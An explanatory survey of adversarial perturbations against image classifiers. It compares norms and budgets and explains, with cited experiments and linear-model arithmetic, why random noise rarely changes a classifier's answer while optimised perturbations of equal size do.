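# How the pattern and position of a perturbation affect whether it fools an image classifier at equal size

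## What it means to compare perturbations of equal size

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or ship. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled pictures. Even a network that is very accurate on ordinary photographs can change its classification when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between it and the original a perturbation. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers knew of such inputs for linear spam filters by 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

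The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it will fool a classifier. Two perturbations of the same size can differ in their pattern and in which pixels they change, and both differences affect the outcome. Comparing them fairly takes care because there are several ways to measure size, and they give results that sometimes differ by a factor of a thousand.

### From pixel values to an answer

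An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number is a coordinate, and d is the number of coordinates. Image files store the values on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). In slides for a University of Washington course, Farhadi and Pratt (2025) present a linear classifier, which is about the simplest kind possible. It multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a table of weights and adds an offset for each class, which gives a score for each of ten classes. It then chooses the class with the highest score.

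A lecture from the computer vision course Stanford CS231n (2025) includes an example small enough to check by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the three classes are cat, dog and ship. The weights for dog are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with an offset of 3.2, so the dog score is 437.9. Cat scores −96.8 and ship scores 60.75. (The slide prints 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the offset of −1.2.) The model classifies the image as a dog because that score is the highest.

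*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard deep network as a feature extractor, meaning every layer except the last, followed by a linear step that turns the features into raw scores called logits.

The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If the four-pixel image really shows a dog, its margin is 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15, and the classifier is right. If it shows a cat, the margin is −534.7, and the classifier is wrong. The images with a margin of zero form the decision boundary of the class. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls this score gap the "logit margin" and uses "margin" for the distance from an image to the boundary. *MMA Training* (2018) likewise defines the margin as the length of the shortest perturbation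 that causes an error. An image can have a large score gap and still lie close to the boundary if the scores change steeply between the two. From here on, "margin" without a qualifier means the score gap.

The gradient measures how steeply the margin changes as each pixel changes. In the four-pixel example, raising the third pixel by one unit adds 2.1 to the dog score and 0.2 to the ship score, so the margin grows by 1.9. The same change to the fourth pixel raises it by only 0.3. The gradient of the margin is the list of these rates for all four pixels, (1.5, 1.05, 1.9, 0.3). A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, as long as the same class stays in second place. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and is reliable only for small changes, but it still shows which direction to change each coordinate to lower the margin, and how fast the margin falls.

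### The attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines evasion as altering an input at test time so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. An evasion attack succeeds when the perturbation pushes the margin below zero.

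An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, chosen in advance. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines both goals as gaps that the attacker has to close. For an untargeted attack, the gap is the margin. For a targeted attack, it is the highest score among all the other classes minus the score of the chosen one. With the four-pixel dog, the gap is 377.15 for an untargeted attack and 534.7 for one targeting "cat". The untargeted task can never be the harder one, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes gives better results in practice than a single untargeted attempt, because the search procedures are imperfect.

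Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the model, who can therefore compute gradients directly, and "black-box" for one who can at most submit images and look at what comes back. Partial knowledge, say of the architecture without the parameters, is "grey-box". Black-box attackers fall into further groups:

- Score-based attackers receive the scores or confidences. They can estimate a gradient by nudging the image and watching the scores move. Done one coordinate at a time on a 32×32 colour image, this takes 3,072 queries beyond the first for a single gradient, so much of the work in this area goes into needing fewer.
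- Decision-based attackers receive only the winning class. A small nudge usually tells them nothing, so they tend to start from an image that the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original.
- Transfer attackers compute a perturbation on a substitute model of their own, where they have the gradients, and then try it on the real target.

All of these methods produce an optimised perturbation, which is one whose values are chosen through gradients, search or training to change the model's output. Random noise requires no access because it is drawn without any information about the model or the image.

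### Norms and patch area as budgets

An attacker without limits could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a ship, and "ship" would then be the correct answer. Researchers therefore set a budget, which caps the perturbation's size. The budget rests on the assumption, stated by Carlini and colleagues, that small changes don't alter an image's true class. They also illustrate where this assumption fails. If every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by 0.5, any image can be turned into a plain grey square. Some attacks maximise the damage within a fixed budget, and others look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Both need a measure of size, usually one of four norms.

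The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every coordinate change by up to the limit. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that changed and, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, does not limit how much they change. It isn't strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves its ℓ0 size the same. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines ℓ0 over coordinates and then equates it with the number of altered pixels, but a colour pixel has three coordinates, so the two counts can differ by a factor of three.

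Patch attacks measure size by area instead. The attacker may replace any or all of the pixels inside a compact region but none outside it, which suits physical objects such as the printed eyeglass frames and road-sign stickers that NIST describes. A 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, or 2.4% of the area. With three color channels per pixel, this is equivalent to an ℓ0 budget of 75 coordinates that must all lie within the patch.

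Three changes to a 32×32 colour image show how far these measures disagree. Changing every coordinate by 8/255, or eight steps on the scale of the image file, gives an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. Turning one black pixel white in the original image instead moves three coordinates from 0 to 1, which gives a length of √3 = 1.73, so the two changes are practically the same size by the ℓ2 measure. Changing every coordinate in a 5×5 square by 0.2 also gives a length of 1.73.

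| Change to a 32×32 colour image | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 (coordinates) | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 | 0.031 |
| A 5×5 square, every coordinate by 0.2 | 1.73 | 15 | 75 | 0.2 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first change is 32 times as large as the single-pixel change under ℓ1 and 1,024 times as large under ℓ0. But under ℓ∞, the single-pixel change is about 32 times as large as the first.

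Standard inequalities, given for instance in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), limit how much these measures of size can differ. A perturbation's ℓ2 size is between 1 and √d times its ℓ∞ size, and its ℓ1 size is between 1 and √d times its ℓ2 size, where d is the number of coordinates. Both ratios are largest when every coordinate changes by the same amount and smallest when only one coordinate changes. Larger images allow larger differences, as √d rises from about 55 for a 32×32 colour image to about 388 for a 224×224 one, a common input size for larger networks.

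The disagreement also appears in the perturbations that attacks produce. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports running a gradient attack under separate ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits and counting how many of the resulting perturbations also satisfied the other limits. In all four test cases, no perturbation made under the ℓ1 limit satisfied the ℓ∞ limit, and none made under the ℓ∞ limit satisfied the ℓ1 limit. The main overlap was between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. All the ℓ2 perturbations satisfied the ℓ∞ limit in two cases, but only 0.3% and 16% did in the other two. These percentages depend on the limits chosen, so they don't establish a general rule about norms, but they do show that a claim of "equal size" needs to specify the norm.

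### What a budget leaves open

With the norm and limit fixed, the attacker still has to choose how much to change each coordinate. Suppose every coordinate must move by exactly 8/255, up or down. There are 2 to the power 3,072 ways to pick the signs, and all of these perturbations have the same size in all four norms. One of them brightens the whole picture evenly, while nearly all of the others look like faint static. Size cannot explain any difference in their effects on a classifier, and the difference between noise and optimised patterns is very large.

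A second choice is the support, the set of pixels that the perturbation changes. For example, a 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 784 positions. The amount of freedom depends on the norm, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, while all coordinates share an ℓ1 or ℓ0 budget.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, note that an ℓ1 budget does not determine how concentrated a perturbation is, so they also cap the change to any one coordinate. Their main ℓ1 budget is 4 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. An attacker could use that whole budget on four coordinates without a cap, but would have to change at least 128 with a cap of 8/255.

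Counting the changed coordinates can mislead. If one coordinate moves by 1 and a hundred move by 0.01, the ℓ0 size is 101, yet half of the total change is in one coordinate. Shirian and colleagues therefore report an "effective support", the square of the ℓ1 size divided by the square of the ℓ2 length. When k coordinates change by equal amounts, the effective support is k, so the three perturbations in the table have effective supports of 3,072, 75 and 3. For the first example it is about 4, which seems a fairer description than 101.

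The attacker also chooses whether to make a new perturbation for each image or a single one for many. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many images. The attacker computes it beforehand from a sample of images and can't adapt it to each new image, but applying it takes only an addition.

### A fair random baseline and a fair count

Comparing an optimised perturbation with random noise shows what optimisation contributes, provided the noise has the same size in the same norm. If each coordinate's change is drawn uniformly from between −8/255 and 8/255, the noise stays within the same ℓ∞ budget as the sign patterns above, but its typical ℓ2 length is only 1.00 instead of 1.74. Noise that changes every coordinate by exactly 8/255, with random signs, matches the sign patterns in every norm. Clipping can also make sizes unequal, because pixel values must stay between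 0 and 1 and part of a nominal perturbation may be lost when it is added to the image. Some attacks also use less than their full budget, so Shirian and colleagues match perturbations by the size an attack actually used.

The noise should also cover the same pixels as the perturbation. Comparing an optimised patch with noise spread over the whole image changes both pattern and position, so the result can't separate their effects. Noise confined to the same patch isolates the effect of the pattern. To isolate the effect of position, one would move the patch and choose its values by the same method. A universal perturbation should likewise be compared with a single random pattern reused on every image.

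The result of a random-noise test also depends on the number of draws per image. A single draw per image measures how often noise of that size causes an error. Taking the best of many draws measures whether any of them does, which can give a very different figure. If each draw had one chance in 10,000 of fooling the model on a given image, 10,000 independent draws would have a 63% chance of including at least one success. Carlini and colleagues recommend 10,000 or more draws per image as a check on other attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues draw roughly as many random points as the attack under test makes queries, so that the two are compared at similar effort. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) looks for the largest noise at which no more than 1% of 500 draws change the model's answer. Picking the draw that worked uses the model's output, so taking the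 best of many is a very crude black-box search. One draw is therefore the cleaner baseline for measuring what noise does by itself.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack. If images it already misclassified were counted too, a perturbation that does nothing would have a 10% success rate against a model that is wrong on 10% of clean images. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and noise makes it misclassify 9 of those while an optimised perturbation makes it misclassify 810. The success rates are 1% and 90%, a ninetyfold difference. Including the 100 original errors and dividing by all 1,000 images would give 10.9% and 91%, which is only about an eightfold difference. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) defines an adversarial example as one the model classified correctly before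 the attack, but the formula in Cinà and colleagues divides by all the images in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change of answer, even when the first answer was already wrong.

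## Why random noise rarely changes the answer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared optimised perturbations with random noise on small classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise, which draws each pixel's change independently from a bell curve, left accuracy at 51% with a standard deviation of 1, although a person could hardly read the digits.

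Standard deviation here means the root-mean-square change per pixel, so multiplying it by √784 = 28 gives the ℓ2 length. This length is about 1.7 for the optimised perturbations and 28 for the noise. The noise was about sixteen times as large but caused half as many errors.

The method guarantees the 0%, because Szegedy and colleagues searched each image for the shortest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss for the chosen class, adjusting the weight until the class changed. The informative number is 0.06, the average size of the perturbations they found. The search is approximate, so the true minimum may be smaller. The caption with the 51% doesn't identify the model.

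### Noise at matching sizes

The same paper tested six models with noise much closer in size to the optimised perturbations. Three are linear classifiers that differ in weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small during training. Two are networks with two hidden layers, and the last is a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. The table compares their errors under noise with their errors on clean training images.

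| Model | Errors, clean | Errors, noise 0.1 | Errors, noise 0.3 | Average optimised size for 100% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium decay | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong decay | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 units | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.086 |

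The model that misclassifies 18.3% of the noisy images also misclassifies 21.2% of the clean ones, so the noise does not explain its high error rate. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds at most about a quarter of a percentage point to any model's error rate. Two of the linear models have lower error rates with noise than without, presumably because the noisy test used a different sample of images. At a standard deviation of 0.3, which is two to five times the optimised size, noise adds between 1.3 and 8.9 percentage points.

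Another experiment on test images comes closest to comparing random noise with optimised perturbations at equal size. Szegedy and colleagues trained three networks, two on one half of the training set and one on the other half. These networks misclassify 2.0% to 2.1% of clean test images. Random noise of size 0.06 raises the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while optimised perturbations with average sizes of 0.058 to 0.062 raise it to 100%.

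They also tested each network on the perturbations made for the others. Scaled up to 0.1, perturbations made for a network trained on the other half of the data caused errors on 22% to 50% of the images, against less than 3% for random noise of that size. An attacker can therefore do much better than random noise without having seen the target's training images, because networks that learn the same task share much of what makes an optimised pattern effective.

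### What noise does to a linear score

The gap appears even in a linear classifier, where we can calculate it. The margin is w·x + b, where x is the image, w is the gradient of the margin and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A perturbation r then changes the margin by w·r, whatever the image is.

Suppose a perturbation r has ℓ2 length ε. It changes the margin by w·r, which equals ε‖w‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between r and w. An attacker points r directly against w, where the cosine is −1, and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its cosine is zero on average. To find the cosine's typical size, take d perpendicular axes, where d is the number of input dimensions and one axis lies along w. The squared cosines between r and these axes add up to 1, and all have the same average, so that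 average is 1/d and the typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. Noise therefore typically moves the margin by about ε‖w‖₂/√d, and half the time it raises the margin.

In the earlier four-pixel example, √d is 2, and noise typically has half the effect of the best perturbation. For a small colour image with 3,072 coordinates, √d is about 55, and noise has less than 2% of the effect. A typical random direction in that space is within about one degree of perpendicular to w.

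In high dimensions, random noise almost never comes close to the best direction. Suppose the boundary is so near that the optimised perturbation reaches it with half its budget. Noise of length ε then crosses only if its cosine with the attacker's direction is at least 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees or less. In four dimensions, about a fifth of random directions are that close. In 3,072 dimensions, the required cosine is almost 28 times the typical one, and only about 2 in 10^194 directions are close enough. Making 10,000 draws per image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, would raise the chance of at least one crossing to about 2 in 10^190.

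Longer noise is more likely to change the answer. To cross a flat boundary in 1% of draws, noise in 3,072 dimensions has to be about 24 times as long as the shortest perturbation that crosses it. (The 24 is √d divided by 2.33, where d is the number of dimensions and 2.33 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 1% of the time.) Noise of any length crosses a single flat boundary in at most half of all draws, because the other half point away from it.

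The calculation bears on an early disagreement about what adversarial examples are. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit, and suggested that these might be spread through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. But noise of moderate length also misses the far side of a flat boundary, which is half of the entire space. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued for this flat-boundary picture, in which direction matters far more than the exact point. When they moved an image steadily along one optimised direction, the classifier kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of perturbation sizes, which is hard to reconcile with scattered pockets.

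### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues made the argument for an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The attacker shifts every coordinate by ε, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. These changes add up, so the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the number of coordinates times the average size of a weight. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the margin typically changes by only ε‖w‖₂.

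For the four-pixel image, the weights are 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3, so the two figures are 4.75ε and 2.66ε. There are only 16 ways to choose the signs, so random noise matches the best choice once in 16 draws on average. If there are 3,072 coordinates with weights of equal size, and the attacker can again reach the boundary with half the budget, random noise crosses it only when at least three quarters of the signs are right. The chance of this is about 1 in 10^176, the same as that of getting at least 2,304 heads in 3,072 coin tosses.

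The gap widens with image size. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels multiplies the number of coordinates by 49. If the weights keep the same average size and spread, the optimised perturbation's effect on the score grows 49-fold at the same ε, while the effect of random signs grows only sevenfold. With enough coordinates, changes that all push a linear score the same way can alter it substantially, even if each is smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image file discards changes that small, so a classifier should ignore them. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar effect on photographs with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Optimised perturbations averaging 0.0065 per coordinate over 64 images, less than two steps on the 0–255 scale, made it classify every image as an ostrich.

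*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows how the ratio of the two effects, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, depends on the weights. If all weights have the same size, the ratio is √d, or 55 for our small colour image. If they follow a bell curve, it is about 0.8 times √d, or 44. If the classifier uses a single coordinate, the ratio is 1, and the only advantage of optimising the perturbation over picking its sign at random is that the sign is certain to be right. High dimension therefore protects a classifier from noise only if the score depends on many of the coordinates.

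When the perturbation's ℓ1 norm is limited, the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest weight. For normally distributed weights, the formula of Franceschi and colleagues gives a gap between this attack and random noise of a factor of about √(2d ln d), or roughly 220 for 3,072 coordinates. The gap is larger here because noise is spread over coordinates with smaller weights.

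Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on noise protects a network from attack. They trained a network on MNIST digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, then attacked it with perturbations built from the signs of the gradient. The network misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, hardly better than the 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%, while training on optimised perturbations lowered the figure to 17.9%. The same arithmetic explains why noise training failed. If noise barely moves the score, a network can learn to cope with it without changing how it responds to the directions that move the score more.

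### Measurements of the gap

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, the paper whose noise test allows errors in at most 1% of 500 draws, turns this rough calculation into a theorem. For a linear classifier with two classes, the longest noise that passes such a test exceeds the average distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to √d. The constants depend on the permitted share of errors. With 1% errors and 3,072 coordinates, the factor is between 17 and 38, which agrees with the 24 calculated above.

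The paper then tests the gap on MNIST fours and fives, with each image scaled to a length of 1. A linear classifier withstood random noise of length 0.97 on average, while an optimised perturbation of length 0.08 was enough to change its answer. The ratio is 12, which matches √784 divided by 2.33. Classifiers that use products of two or three pixel values had ratios of 11 and 10, so the gap isn't limited to linear classifiers. The average distance from a digit to the nearest example of the other digit was only 0.72, so random noise could move an image farther than that and still leave the linear classifier's answer unchanged 99% of the time.

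*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) directly compares random noise with optimised perturbations at equal ℓ∞ budgets on deep networks. The networks were a 62-layer ResNet and a 16-layer VGG, tested on CIFAR-10. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image. The optimised perturbations came from the basic iterative method, which repeats small steps along the signs of the gradient.

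| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, random noise | 92% | 92% | 87% | 76% |
| ResNet, optimised | 92% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG, random noise | 89% | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| VGG, optimised | 89% | 44% | 2% | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favours the optimised perturbations, because Song and colleagues used uniform noise, which at 8/255 has only about 61% of the ℓ2 length of a pattern that uses the full budget everywhere. This difference is much too small to explain the result. Noise at 16/255 is far longer than any perturbation within the 2/255 limit, yet the ResNet still classifies 76% of the images correctly. That is still 16 points lower than its accuracy without noise, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, noise of up to 25/255 lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 93% to 71%.

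Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions on VGG-19, a 19-layer network, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They had fitted one constant in their formula to a linear MNIST classifier. Without refitting it, they closely predicted how much noise VGG-19 withstood on 200 photographs, across a range of norms. The formula also predicts that such a network should tolerate coarse rounding of the pixel values, because rounding errors behave much like noise. In a test on 8,000 photographs, most could be cut to about 3 bits per value, or eight levels instead of 256, before the network's answer changed.

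In a test on 30,000 photographs, researchers added noise only to the nearly white pixels and held its total amount fixed. The noise was therefore concentrated on a few pixels in images with little white and spread widely in mostly white ones. The length of noise that changed the answer in 15% of draws was mostly between 0.5√d and 2√d times the length of the shortest optimised perturbation. It exceeded that range for some images with a great deal of white, perhaps because white pixels are often background, to which the classifier responds less. Concentrating random noise on a few pixels therefore makes rather little difference, as long as those pixels are typical of the image.

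### Noise with a little optimisation

Random noise and full optimisation are the two ends of a range. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases in between, which they call semi-random noise. They draw m random directions and restrict the attacker to combinations of them. When m = 1, the attacker can only lengthen or reverse a single random direction, and when m = d, there is no restriction.

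With a linear classifier, an attacker restricted to m random directions out of d can exploit only the part of the weight vector w that lies within those directions. On average, this part has m/d of w's squared length, so it is about √(m/d) times as long as w. The shortest successful perturbation must therefore be about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction.

Because of the square root, an attacker who can combine even a small number of random directions needs a much smaller perturbation than random noise does. If m is 1% of d, which is about 31 directions out of 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image, the perturbation needs to be only 10 times the minimal length, compared with about 55 times for noise. If the minimal perturbation is far below what people can see, one ten times as large may still escape notice. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cauliflower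 that a VGG network can be made to classify as an artichoke. The random noise needed is plainly visible, since √d is about 400, but the change is much fainter when the attacker can combine just ten random directions.

They then tested the rule on four deep networks, using 1,000 images for each. The table gives the measured length divided by the length the rule predicts, so 1 means perfect agreement. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across images.

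| Network and images | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted factor √(d/m) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
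| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

Although the rule was derived from linear classifiers, on average it is never off by more than 10%. The spread is widest for MNIST, where 1% of 784 coordinates leaves the attacker only about eight directions, so the result depends more on which ones are drawn. Both lengths in each ratio come from an approximate search, so the perturbations compared in the table may be longer than the shortest ones that fool the classifier.

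The measurements stop at m = d/100, so they don't cover a single random direction (m = 1). The theory is also loose in that case, because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary, and a perturbation along it would then have to be enormously long to cross. With the theorem's failure parameter set at 1%, its bounds for m = 1 range from about a quarter of √d to 165 times √d. The √d rule for plain noise therefore describes typical draws, and individual draws vary widely around it.

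Fawzi and colleagues also tested non-random directions, using perturbations built from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about one combination available for every 228 coordinates. The resulting perturbation changed a network's answer to "pineapple", though the words were invisible to the eye. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover this case, but the experiment suggests that an attacker can choose a pattern for its content and still find a version that fools the classifier.

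### How flat the boundary has to be

The proof applies to deep networks only if the decision boundary does not bend much. To measure bending, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary between two classes at a given point without crossing it. They repeat this for every point on the boundary, and the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. A flat boundary has zero curvature because a ball of any size can touch it without crossing it.

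The condition is strict. For m = 0.01d, the smallest ball must have a radius roughly 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the radius must be more than 15,000 times that distance. It has to be this large because random noise travels much farther than an optimised perturbation before it reaches the boundary, and a bend that is negligible over the shorter distance can matter over one 55 times as long.

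This curvature is hard to measure in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices, each containing the shortest optimised perturbation and one random direction. The boundary looked almost straight in these slices, except at corners where the boundaries with two classes meet. These corners don't violate the condition, because it applies to each pair of classes separately. In one of the three settings, the curvature estimated from the slices was low enough for the theorem to hold with m at a thousandth of d. However, a slice can miss a sharp bend in another direction, and the authors note that its curvature isn't the quantity in their theorem. The close agreement in the table above is probably better evidence, though it is also indirect.

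Franceschi and colleagues use a weaker condition. They require only that the boundary near each image fits between two parallel flat surfaces, and they allow exceptions if they are rare among random draws. This condition suits networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so produce boundaries with many small kinks.

Song and colleagues construct a classifier that is accurate without having such a boundary. They start from their ResNet, which correctly classifies 92.0% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 87.3% of images with random noise of up to 8/255. They add a PixelCNN, a separate model that estimates how probable an image is in bits per coordinate, where more bits mean a less probable image. Of the 10,000 clean test images, 175 exceed 4.5 bits, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. The new classifier gives the ResNet's answer for images below 4.5 bits and picks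 a class at random for all others.

By their calculation, this classifier is right on about 90.6% of clean images but only 11.0% of noisy ones, barely better than guessing among ten classes. A normal ResNet tolerates the same noise. At most half of all random draws can cross a single flat boundary, but here nearly all of them cross the 4.5-bit threshold, so the boundary can't be flat and must wrap closely around the clean images on almost every side.

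Accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't imply robustness to noise. The √d rule depends on the kind of boundary a network has learned, not just on the data's high dimension. Song and colleagues attribute the robustness of ordinary networks to their inductive bias, meaning the tendency of an architecture and its training to favour some solutions over others. Their classifier is artificial, and I know of no reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything like it, but it shows that accuracy and the number of pixels can't explain the gap on their own.

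### Convolutional networks before training

The deep networks in these measurements were all designed in 2016 or earlier, so the results don't show how large the gap is for the image models of 2025 and 2026, many of which are far bigger or use other architectures. Recent theoretical work has instead shifted towards untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study two-class convolutional networks with untrained weights drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the network's answer for a given image. If most pixel values are clearly nonzero, the step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of the image and d is its number of coordinates. Relative to the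 length of the image, this bound shrinks as d grows. Apart from the constant, it cannot be improved in general, because a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of about this length. Earlier theorems established the same bound only for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer.

Their proof shows why the curvature question matters less here. They establish three facts that hold with high probability:

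- The network's output for the image is at most some constant a, in absolute value.
- The gradient at the image has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

Following the gradient downhill over that distance lowers a positive output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. That is more than a, so the sign flips. The third fact replaces the assumption about flatness in the earlier theorems, and Daniely and Mehalel prove it from the randomness of the weights.

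The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a width that doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next, and a large enough image. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, must also be smooth. This excludes ReLU, though the paper conjectures that a similar proof would work for it. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem gives no figure for a particular network, and it makes no claim about random noise. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that short optimised perturbations exist for untrained convolutional networks, so flaws in the training images can't be the whole explanation.

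## What errors under noise reveal about adversarial examples

Random noise seldom changes a classifier's answer, but large enough noise sometimes does. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that these errors imply that adversarial examples exist and can be used to estimate how far they are from the original image. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, we should expect a much smaller perturbation to fool it too. Adversarial examples would then need no explanation beyond the fact that classifiers make mistakes on noisy images.

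### The argument and its formula

The error set E contains every image that the classifier gets wrong. Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes a picture's correct class, so any change of answer around a correctly classified picture counts as an error. Their argument has three premises:

1. Networks misclassify some noisy copies of pictures that they classify correctly without noise.
2. If the decision boundary near a picture is flat, the share of noisy copies that fall on the wrong side determines the distance from the picture to its nearest error.
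3. The boundaries of real networks are flat enough for this distance to be about right.

If all three hold, attacks find errors about as close as the noise errors would lead us to expect.

It is hard to make the first premise false, even by training on noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

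The second premise is a short piece of mathematics. For a flat boundary, E is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side, and the distance is

d(x₀, E) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here x₀ is the clean image, and d(x₀, E) is the ℓ2 distance from it to the nearest error. The noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the model misclassifies. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the t for a given probability. When μ is below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the minus sign makes the distance positive.

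Whether a noisy copy crosses a flat boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it perpendicular to that boundary. This movement is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the image has. It exceeds the distance to the boundary with probability Φ(−d(x₀, E)/σ), and setting this probability equal to μ gives the formula.

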